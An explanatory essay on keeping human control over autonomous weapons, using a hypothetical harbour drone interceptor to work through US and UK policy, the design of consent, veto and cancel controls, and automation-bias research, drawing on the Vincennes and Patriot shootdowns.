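Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it removes references to a deputy general counsel for certain drone programmes, who was to help coordinate a review before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The correction changes who handles the reviews but, on this account, leaves the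 pressure for speed in place.

The Pentagon is also changing how it organises the purchase and use of such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new command to be ready for initial operations by October 2027. Its planners were to discuss special acquisition powers with Congress by the end of 2026. Those powers could affect which office submits an autonomous weapon for approval but would not in themselves exempt the weapon from needing it.

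### Criticism of the directive and the British alternative

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons, and said it did not radically change the 2012 policy. It also noted that the directive is valid only for a limited period. The order of June 2026 strengthens that point by showing how quickly a new administration can reopen the rules, which would be harder to change if they were set by a binding treaty.

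Supporters value the same flexibility. Breaking Defense reported that experts welcomed the 2023 version for its clearer procedure, including the flowchart and the working group, although it imposed no major new limits. Horowitz told NOTUS that its drafters had meant it to adapt to new technology. Flexibility helps in the harbour, where requiring the operator's consent is workable against a few slow boats but may be impossible against a fast missile. A rule that required consent everywhere would forbid some useful defences and still would not ensure that the operator looked at the picture before consenting.

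The flexible standard would be easier to defend if outsiders could see how officials apply it. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. Without published decisions, designers have no precedents for what "appropriate" means, and critics cannot check whether reviewers ever demand more control. Critics have some reason to check, because congressional auditors found that AI projects did not always follow the department's separate guidelines on responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

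The United Kingdom also uses a flexible standard. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, directs how defence organisations should apply the policy's ethical principles.

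Britain's JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, including systems that carry no weapons, whereas the American directive applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not they use AI. The harbour's classification software would come under JSP 936 even if it only advised the operator. A gun that fired by itself on a few fixed tests of speed and direction might fall outside JSP 936 if it used no AI, though it would still need a legal review. Under the American directive that gun would be an autonomous weapon, and its designer would have to obtain senior approval or document an exemption.

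## Building the controls for approving, redirecting and cancelling

Directive 3000.09 calls for clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions, but the designer decides what each control does, what the operator sees before using it, and what the machine does by default if the operator doesn't respond. An operator judging several boats will sometimes miss a prompt, so the default action needs as much thought as the other two decisions.

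### One command from activation to confirmation

In the harbour, a command to the interceptor goes through these steps:

| Step | What the operator must see | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The mode (off, consent or veto) and who has control | The interceptor stays off |
| Limits on area, time and target | The permitted area on the map, the time when permission ends, and who set both | The interceptor cannot launch without limits, and stands down when they expire |
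| Proposal | The boat, a recent picture, the reason, and everything the interceptor will do | The proposal stays on the screen until it expires |
| Approval or veto | A countdown, and what will happen when it reaches zero | Under consent the proposal lapses; under veto the interceptor launches |
| Redirection | The old target, the new one, and the limits that will apply | The interceptor continues towards the approved boat |
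| Cancellation | The time left in which cancelling will still work | The attack goes ahead |
| Confirmation | Whether the interceptor has received the command and changed course | The console sounds an alarm and sends the command again |

In a consent system, the interceptor stays at the pier until the operator approves a launch. After launch, the attack goes ahead unless the operator cancels it, as in a veto system, so the cancel control matters as much as the approve button.

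The operator has to know the mode because the same input can have different effects in different modes. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew tried to program a 3-degree descent, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. A harbour console with one button that approves launches in consent mode and stops them in veto mode could lead to the same kind of mistake. Approving and stopping should have separate buttons whose functions never change.

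A proposal needs an expiry time. The software displays an attack boat when it is 4.6 km from the pier, and the interceptor needs 50 seconds to reach the 1 km line. The boat covers another kilometre in those 50 seconds, so the interceptor must leave before the boat is 2 km away. That gives the operator 130 seconds to approve the launch, 50 seconds less than the full decision window. If the operator approved the launch after that, the interceptor would meet the boat too close to the pier.

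Redirecting the interceptor may also remove limits on how it operates. Olson explains that some flight computers delete all the height restrictions on a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots often fail to notice the deletion. If the harbour operator redirects the interceptor from one boat to another, the software might drop the order to hold within 200 metres of a crewed boat. The console should show which limits still apply, and the new target should need its own approval.

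The operator also needs to see which boat the software has selected. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, Colombia, entered "R" for a point called Rozo. The flight computer matched the letter to a beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft almost completely round. The crew took nearly a minute to realise this, and the aircraft flew into rising ground. The interceptor travels 1.2 km in a minute. An operator would notice such an error sooner on a console that highlights the chosen boat and draws the new course before confirmation than on one that accepts a typed number.

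Redirection should also take few steps. In a study of airline pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation came from difficulty in reprogramming it rather than in taking manual control. The harbour operator should be able to stop the interceptor's attack with one action and then choose a new target.

### The last moment at which cancelling works

The legal duty to cancel an attack is of practical use only while the machine can still respond. The designer can calculate when that ends:

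last moment to cancel = time of impact − time for the command to arrive − time for the machine to carry it out

In the earlier example, the interceptor would meet the attack boat 75 seconds after launch, and the operator could cancel until 72 seconds. Suppose the 3-second gap consists of 1 second of radio delay and 2 seconds for the interceptor to turn away. A countdown to impact would mislead the operator, because at 73 seconds it would still show 2 seconds left even though it would be too late to cancel. The console should count down to the cancellation deadline at 72 seconds and then show that cancelling no longer works.

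The last moment to cancel can change during a run. If interference increases the radio delay from 1 second to 4, that moment moves from 72 seconds to 69. The console therefore has to use the delay it is currently measuring rather than the figure in the manual.

An earlier mark would also help, because a judgement takes 30 seconds and the operator has to start it by 42 seconds to finish before cancelling becomes impossible. If an unknown boat appears near the meeting point after that, the operator has to rely on the automatic hold described earlier.

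Different commands stop working at different times. If the interceptor carries an explosive charge, a command to disarm it might need to allow only for the one-second radio delay, so it could work until 74 seconds. The two craft would still collide at a combined speed of 40 metres per second, but without an explosion. The console should not use the label "cancel" for both the disarm command and the command that avoids the collision, because disarming only makes the collision less destructive.

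After pressing the button, the operator needs evidence that the interceptor has carried out the command. The console can show "sent" at once, "received" when the interceptor replies, and "turning away" only when the shore radar measures a new course. If it showed "cancelled" immediately, the operator couldn't tell whether the interceptor had turned away. If the console waits 2 seconds for a reply and then resends the command by a second radio, the operator has to press the button by 70 seconds for the repeat to arrive in time.

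The cancel command must also take priority over whatever the controller is doing. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb. The autopilot kept trimming the nose up while the pilots tried to push it down. The design at the time did not let them override the autopilot by pushing on the control stick, and 264 people died. Such conflicts can also impair the operator's thinking. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) reports an experiment in which a conflict over authority led operators to persist with what they were doing and to narrow their attention. A harbour operator whose cancel command fails may keep pressing the button, so the console should show what is blocking the command and offer an alternative.

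### Pilots who approved plans with hidden conflicts

All these controls depend on the operator noticing that a proposal is wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict, so the group had 240 chances to find one.

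Some clearances contained conflicting goals. Others were sound, but the aircraft's automated systems carried them out inappropriately. Olson and Sarter (1999) explain in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* that their earlier survey of pilots had suggested this difference was important.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the machine's proposed actions. They did particularly badly when the fault was in how the automation carried out a clearance, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected. For example, a pilot who checks that the aircraft will descend may not think to check whether it will also change speed.

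Olson's (1999) dissertation on the same subject, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection and, more surprisingly, so did low trust in the automation. Telling the harbour operator to distrust the software is therefore unlikely to be enough. The operator also has to know what the software should do next and be able to see when it does something else.

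Olson also reports two simulator findings about the display. In one study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another, pilots whose equipment loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically had less work to do but were less aware of their height. They were less likely than the others to notice an instruction to "descend" to a height above their own, and when the aircraft climbed, some responded late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

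This is a reason for each proposal in the harbour to list every effect of approving it. If sending the interceptor to one boat also takes it off guard duty beside another, the proposal should show both effects. The evidence does not favour veto over consent, though, because a pilot who has not noticed a conflict will not veto the plan either.

### Consent and veto with several aircraft

Two individual experiments also gave conflicting results on consent and veto. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, studied people supervising several simulated unmanned aircraft. According to Mitchell and colleagues, consent led to better performance than manual control or veto.

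Mitchell and colleagues found almost the opposite in their own experiment, in which 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft. The veto group scored best and the group given recommendations scored worst, although the difference was clear only in the hard session. They treat the recommendations as the nearest equivalent to consent in the earlier experiment, but the match is loose because the recommendations covered only the schedule, and this group still armed and fired the weapons by hand. The group's poor scores are therefore weak evidence against asking an operator to approve each attack.

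The same experiment shows how a veto can fail. The veto group's warning box named the target and the action and counted down the seconds. It was yellow for arming and red for firing. During each session, some targets were removed from the list, and a red message and a sound told participants not to attack them.

Across all four groups, participants still destroyed these targets eight times in a nominal 60 opportunities, once in the easy session and seven times in the hard one. Mitchell and colleagues state in their summary that the veto group made more of these errors, but they found no statistically significant difference between the groups. With three people in each group and eight errors, the experiment was very unlikely to detect one. The increase from one error to seven was statistically significant, and it suggests that a harbour operator would miss more wrong targets when several orders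 change at once.

The veto group was also about as slow as the manual group to answer questions from a simulated commander. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who did not carry out the attacks themselves had to work harder to keep track of them. So the designer can't assume that switching to veto will free the operator's attention for other boats.

An operator with a veto must decide whether and when to step in. Stepping in early, on weak evidence, may stop a correct action, while waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to intervene. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, explored this dilemma with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would have more freedom to choose their paths and the controller would manage only the exceptions.

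### What a veto is worth

The designer can estimate how many errors a veto will stop:

share of errors stopped = share the operator notices × share of responses that arrive in time

We assume that the operator notices 70% of wrong proposals and that response times after noticing follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. This means the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so most responses fall near the median but a few are much slower. About one in 20 takes longer than 13.7 seconds.

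For a window of T seconds, the share of responses that arrive in time is Φ((ln T − ln 6) ÷ 0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a 10-second window the part inside the brackets is 1.02, and Φ gives 85%. Multiplying by 70% gives 59%. Other windows give:

| Window | Wrong proposals stopped |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 6% |
| 5 seconds | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 59% |
| 15 seconds | 68% |
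| 30 seconds | 70% |

Cutting the window from 10 seconds to 5 more than halves the value of the veto. Extending it beyond 15 seconds adds very little, because by then nearly every operator who has noticed the error has responded. Only a better display, better training or a lighter workload could raise the 70% limit. If the operator noticed 90% of errors, a 10-second window would stop 76% of them.

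All the figures about the operator are assumed. The designer can choose the length of the countdown but must measure the share of errors that operators notice, their median response time and the spread of those times. McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, similarly recommend estimating both the mean and the standard deviation of operators' responses to failures. The spread matters because, with a log standard deviation of 1 rather than 0.5, a 10-second window would stop 49% of errors instead of 59%.

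The designer must also measure how much of the countdown the operator can use. If the picture arrives 2 seconds late and a stop command takes 3 seconds to work, a 10-second countdown leaves the operator 5 seconds, and the veto stops only 25% of errors.

A median of 6 seconds is plausible only if the operator has already judged the boats and only has to notice that the software has picked the wrong one. If the operator has to judge the boat from scratch, and the median is 30 seconds, a 10-second window stops about 1% of errors. The formula also ignores the possibility that operators may notice more errors in a longer window, because they have more time to see a net or a person on deck.

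The same assumptions allow a comparison with consent. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, 80 right and 20 wrong. Under consent, the operator approves every proposal that does not look wrong, and a proposal lapses if the approval comes too late. Response times have the same distribution, and the operator never mistakenly stops a correct proposal.

| | 10-second window | 5-second window |
|---|---|---|
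| Wrong attacks under veto | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong attacks under consent | 5 | 2 |
| Correct attacks under veto | 80 | 80 |
| Correct attacks under consent | 68 | 29 |

With the shorter window, consent prevents 13 of the wrong attacks that would happen under veto, but it also prevents 51 correct ones. Most of those differences come from the operator running out of time, not from better judgement. If the window is that short, the designer is choosing whether the machine attacks or holds when the operator has not made a judgement.

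### Changing control during a mission

The designer can let the control arrangement change during a mission at a planned phase, when the operator chooses, or when the machine detects a trigger.

Changing the controls by phase is the easiest kind of change to predict. For example, the interceptor might need consent to launch, steer itself through the harbour, and accept only a cancel command near the target. Phases that follow a clock can go wrong. If the console switches from consent to veto at 22:00 because the harbour closes then, a late ferry could still be in the channel. The operator should have to confirm that the channel is empty before the switch.

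Barnes and colleagues use the term "adjustable autonomy" for a change made at the operator's discretion. The operator can make the change by calling up a prepared routine, or "play", during the mission. One harbour play might send two interceptors to guard the ferry landing without attacking anything. Operators know about the change because they ordered it, but an overloaded operator may not have time to choose a play.

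Adaptive systems monitor the surroundings or the operator's mental state, automatically take over functions during overload or an emergency, and hand them back in normal conditions. Barnes and colleagues describe a kind of contract that the operator starts before the mission, setting out whether the person or the software has precedence in each decision.

Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, compared two groups of people supervising several aircraft. The level of automation changed according to how well the person was doing in one group, and after set times in the other. Performance did not differ significantly, but the level changed significantly more often in the first group. Neither group chose its own level, so the experiment does not show whether people do better when they choose. McCarley and Wickens list this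 as a question for research, and ask separately whether operators should be able to change the level and whether the system should change it automatically.

Frequent mode changes are a problem in themselves, because the operator has to remember each time what the console will do if they don't respond. Suppose the harbour console changes mode when there are five boats and changes back when there are four. If the number alternates between four and five every 20 seconds, the mode will change every 20 seconds too. The designer could instead have the console change back only after there have been fewer than three boats for two minutes.

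Whether an automatic change moves towards or away from using force matters more than how often it happens. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, tested an automated pilot in a simulated search of the sea. In one version a person had to intervene to keep the aircraft away from enemy ships, and in the other the automated pilot avoided them by itself. The second version led to less damage and more predictable performance, though missions took longer. This supports letting the harbour interceptor stop or steer away without permission, but not letting it attack without permission when the operator is busy.

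*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, would let control pass back and forth between people and machines, usually with the person choosing when. Machines would take over automatically only in limited cases, such as when time is very short or people are about to die. The report also treats human decisions on the use of weapons as a fundamental requirement. The designer of a harbour interceptor could apply this by allowing automatic triggers to make it hold, but requiring a person to choose any mode in which it can attack without consent.

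### Handing control back

A machine can also surprise the operator when it hands back control. Olson notes that people's performance often declines gradually, which gives their colleagues time to help, while machines often stop suddenly. He describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more control force to keep the wings level, but the crew had difficulty seeing how much. When they disengaged it, they were unprepared for the force they needed. The aircraft lost 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they regained control.

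The interceptor's controller could mask a problem in the same way. Suppose the controller is holding 15° of rudder against a strong current when the interceptor's camera fails 10 seconds before impact. It hands the steering to an operator whose joystick is centred, so the rudder straightens and the interceptor swings off course. The operator has to work out where the interceptor is pointing, find the target on another camera and steer while the two craft close the last 400 metres.

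The controller should therefore show how much correction it is applying, for example by displaying the rudder angle and warning the operator when it passes 10°. It should also keep the interceptor on a safe course until the operator accepts control, and the handover should start from the current rudder angle so that the interceptor does not swerve. If there is too little time for these steps, breaking off is safer than handing over control.

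### What the interceptor does when the link fails

If the operator loses the radio link, they can no longer approve, redirect or cancel, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the interceptor will do.

| Default | What the interceptor does | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stops and waits for the link to return | The attack boat gets past, and the interceptor may drift or block the channel |
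| Return | Goes back to the pier | It crosses harbour traffic unsupervised, and an enemy can send it home by jamming the radio |
| Abort | Disarms itself and shuts down | It becomes a drifting hazard that an enemy may capture, and the defence does not resume when the link does |
| Continue within limits | Attacks only the approved boat, within the permitted area and time | Nobody can cancel if a fishing boat appears |

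Israel's Trophy system, when mounted on uncrewed vehicles, is reportedly designed to shut down if its link fails, which is a form of abort. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which Barnes and colleagues quote, set a rule for weapons on uncrewed vehicles that rely on an operator to select targets. After losing communications, such a weapon could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected, but the wording left room for it to continue against an approved target. The Pentagon has since replaced that version, so the designer has to check the rule in force.

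An enemy who can choose when to jam the radio could exploit either default for a lost link, by jamming every run if the interceptor always returned, or by waiting for a ferry to approach and then jamming the cancel command if it always continued. If links failed at random, continuing might look like the best default. Suppose the link fails on 50 of 1,000 runs, and on 4% of all runs something appears that would make the operator cancel. Continuing would then lead to about two attacks that the operator would have cancelled, while returning would let about 48 attack boats past the interceptor.

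The designer can combine defaults according to how far the run has gone. Suppose the link fails 40 seconds after launch, and the interceptor stops after 3 seconds without a signal. It can hold for about 50 seconds, the same as when it stopped for the fishing boat, and still defend the pier if the link returns and the operator tells it to resume. If the link stays down, the interceptor can disarm itself and return by a route that avoids the ferry landing. A failure after 72 seconds makes no difference, because by then the operator can no longer cancel.

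How long the interceptor waits before treating the link as lost is also a compromise. A one-second wait would make it stop at every brief dropout, while a 10-second wait would let it travel 200 metres with nobody able to cancel.

The operator should see the chosen default before approving the launch, since the interceptor cannot report afterwards what it will do. The shore radar can still show whether the interceptor has stopped or turned for home. The console should also keep sending any cancel command, because the interceptor's receiver may still work even if its reports have stopped.

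## Testing whether the operator can really exercise control

An operator with a working cancel button, an accurate countdown and a sensible default if the link is lost may still let the wrong attack go ahead. American crews shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly military aircraft in 2003, although in each case somebody had the authority to hold fire. The inquiries that followed help to distinguish what the machine measured from what people believed, and a test of the harbour system has to make the same distinction.

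### The USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed it in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

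Crowe found that the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing, and its transponder, which answers radio queries about an aircraft's identity, was sending a Mode III code. But a crew member detected a Mode II code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use, and announced that the contact was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The equipment did not follow a moving contact automatically, and its range setting was still on the area around Bandar Abbas, so it may have picked up a different aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre questioned the identification.

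The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member began to report that it was descending. Three others supported this, though they may not have reached the conclusion independently. In fact, the airliner was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The inquiry did not find a satisfactory explanation for the mistake.

Rogers believed that an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was heading for his ship, probably to support the gunboats, and it had not answered repeated radio warnings. He ordered the launch himself, so the arrangement was closer to consent than to veto. He had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and he decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

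Crowe argued that neither error was critical. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way, and a climbing aircraft could still have attacked from nine miles away. This is a better defence of the captain than of the system he worked under. If the starting label was "assumed hostile", the crew needed evidence to hold fire rather than to shoot, and they had very little time to find any.

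People also disagreed about whether to blame the crew or the equipment. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* cited Pentagon sources who said that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. Crowe similarly held that Aegis had performed as designed, since nobody had ever claimed that it could identify types of aircraft. Yet he recommended that the navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and that it put the vital data there so that a captain would not have to shift attention between displays. If the crew misread the altitude partly because the display did not make the trend obvious, the design was also at fault.

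The crew of another ship, the USS *Sides*, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. This is evidence that the aircraft could have been identified correctly, although the *Sides* was not in the gun battle and its crew may have had more attention to spare. Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran, for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it, but his argument about blame doesn't explain why one crew recognised a civilian aircraft and the other didn't.

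Crowe's first account of the shootdown was also wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor. Testers of the harbour system therefore need to record the sensor data, screens, commands and voices rather than rely on what operators remember.

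### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires the operator's consent to fire, while its automatic mode fires unless the operator vetoes it. Hawley (2017) worked with Patriot as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little risk of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a target, and the military would have tolerated great risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operates much lower, among many more objects that are hard to classify.

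Early studies, including Hawley's, suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first advised against using it. That guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control directly. Hawley believes the Army's satisfaction with the results led to complacency. He warned about the automatic mode in 1992 but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

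By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft. In the table below, the Tornado column is based on the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and the other column is based on Hawley.

| | British Tornado, March 2003 | US Navy F-18, April 2003 |
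|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Tracked a real aircraft but received no usable identification signal | Produced a false track because of electromagnetic interference |
| Display | An anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars | A ballistic missile |
| What people believed | The missile was attacking their battery | The launchers would get ready but not fire |
| Mode | Accounts leave this unclear | Automatic, with the launchers on standby |
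| Time | About a minute to decide | Little or none between the order and the launch, but some to abort in flight |

Hawley traces both accidents to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. The British summary describes a crew deciding whether to engage, which could mean approving the shot or failing to stop it. It also records that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

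After the Tornado was lost, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before Patriot fired. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and its missile destroyed the F-18. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it under pressure.

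An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, because it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. A simulator could help settle such a dispute. If testers gave 20 other crews the same tracks and messages, without telling them what had happened, and only two aborted the missile, the Army would have more reason to change the system than to reprimand the director.

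CNAS (2017) attributes the two shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. The change of procedure between the shootdowns also contributed. It added a step at which a person could hold fire, but it also changed the effect of the word "ready", and at least one person in the chain of command did not take this into account.

### Bias, vigilance and awareness

Automation bias can lead an operator to follow a wrong output despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). In the harbour, the operator might approve an attack on a mislabelled fishing boat or overlook an attack boat that the software had not flagged.

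The Tornado case looks like an error of commission, although the crew had only a minute to find evidence against the label. The *Vincennes* fits less well, because Aegis had the right altitude and people passed on the wrong one. A console that made operators more sceptical of the software might therefore have helped the Patriot crew but not Captain Rogers.

Loss of vigilance is a decline in the ability to notice rare events during a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 while studying a problem that affected radar operators. His participants watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Patriot crews had a harsher version of this task, which the general who asked for Hawley's help in 2004 described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of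 panic".

An operator can lose situation awareness while wide awake and sceptical. The tactical director in the F-18 case was actively managing the threat, but he had lost track of what the launchers would do. Shorter watches would not have corrected that, but a console that displayed "launchers will fire when ready" might have.

### What experiments have measured

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel on a missile-control simulation. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and on situation awareness. This is good evidence that overload alone can cause awareness to fail, since the experiment did not rely on bad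 automated advice. It also supports testing above the expected load, because a test with 12 missiles would not have revealed the decline.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied trust in a machine's advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, participants received advice attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

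That pattern is a reason to test operators after a short introductory course, which might take them from distrust to excessive trust. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. They also surveyed members of the public, and trained crews may behave differently.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a visual task and decided whether to kill them in a simulation. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions most of the time, and their performance fell substantially. Deferring made some sense from their point of view, since they were unsure of what they had seen and had reason to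 think the robot might know better. An operator looking at a one-pixel figure on a screen is in a similar position.

Participants in these experiments could see the machine's advice and were free to reject it, which is all that a rule requiring only the operator's consent provides. The experiments show which errors to look for, but they do not predict how often a trained operator will make them, because none reproduces a harbour watch.

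### What training and displays can change

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews in *Automation bias and errors*. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and having a partner made no difference to either. The harbour designer therefore can't assume that a second operator will catch what the first misses, particularly if both are watching the same display. A second operator is still useful for sharing a heavy workload.

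Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tried a more practical kind of training with 24 participants, who used a simulated control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice significantly more thoroughly, but some participants still followed the advice when it was wrong. Harbour trainees should therefore see the software fail several times, and in different ways, before they stand a watch.

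Better displays have a mixed record too. Some of the pilots in Olson's account opened the right page and still overlooked the error on it. Crowe's proposal for an altitude label seems sensible, but its value depends on whether crews would notice it during a gunfight. Researchers could test this by running the same approach with different crews, some with the label and some without, and comparing how many correctly report a climb.

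Hawley's account also shows the risk of making changes without such a comparison. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby was a quick and reasonable response to the loss of the Tornado, but a rehearsal in which someone ordered the launchers to ready would have exposed the problem before it killed a pilot.

### A test plan for the harbour

The test should use ordinary watch crews with ordinary training, since developers know too much about the system. The crews should work in the real control room with simulated boats and a disarmed interceptor. The team needs to test them under at least five sets of conditions.

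| Condition | What the test team does | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic load | Sends one, four, six and ten boats, with radio calls and changes of orders | The number of boats at which judgement turns into routine approval |
| Planted machine errors | Labels a fishing boat as hostile, leaves an attack boat unflagged, or selects the wrong boat after a redirection | Errors of commission and omission |
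| Degraded sensors | Adds rain, salt on a lens or video that arrives two seconds late | Whether operators notice that the picture has become unreliable |
| Lost link | Cuts the radio before launch, during the run and just before the last moment to cancel | Whether operators know what the interceptor will do without them |
| Long quiet watch | Runs a full eight-hour watch with one event at an unpredictable time | Loss of vigilance |

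The team should also test difficult conditions together, because the *Vincennes* crew faced an ambiguous aircraft during a gun battle. A test with ten boats in heavy rain is harder than separate tests with ten boats and with heavy rain.

If half of the proposals contain planted errors, operators will soon become suspicious and check everything, so the results will make the system look better than it is. If only one in 100 is wrong, the team needs 30,000 proposals to observe 300 errors. A workable compromise is to run most trials with frequent errors, to measure whether operators can recognise them, and then repeat some of the same errors during long watches. The difference between the two results estimates how much performance depends on expecting errors.

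The team can measure automation bias by showing matched groups of operators the same recordings of boats with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. If operators misjudge 10% of the boats without a label and 30% with a wrong one, the wrong label accounts for about 20 percentage points of the error, and the other 10 come from the difficulty of the picture.

### Measures that a single score would hide

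An overall accuracy score can make a useless operator look competent. Suppose three operators each respond to the same 200 software proposals, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong.

| Operator | Correct approvals | Mistaken vetoes | Correct vetoes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets everything go ahead | 160 of 160 | 0 | 0 of 40 | 80% |
| Stops everything | 0 of 160 | 160 | 40 of 40 | 20% |
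| Judges each proposal | 152 of 160 | 8 | 34 of 40 | 93% |

An operator who lets every proposal go ahead scores 80% without looking at any of the boats. If only two of the 200 proposals were wrong, that operator would score 99%. The team should therefore report correct approvals, correct vetoes and mistaken vetoes separately, and count a response only if it arrives in time to take effect. In veto mode, an approval is a decision to let the attack proceed. The team has to distinguish it from silence, perhaps by asking the operator afterwards to explain the choice.

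Response time should be measured from when the information appears on the console until the command takes effect. The team needs the full distribution of times, including late responses and unnoticed errors. Calculating the median from successful vetoes alone leaves out slow operators and makes the time window seem more adequate than it is. The measured values can then replace the assumed ones in the earlier estimate of a veto's value.

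To test whether operators understand the current mode, the team pauses the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the screens and asks what the interceptor will do if nobody touches the controls. It also asks what particular commands will do, then checks the answers against the mode the system recorded. The tactical director in the F-18 case would probably have been wrong about what bringing the launchers to ready would do, and that answer would have been a warning even if no false track had appeared.

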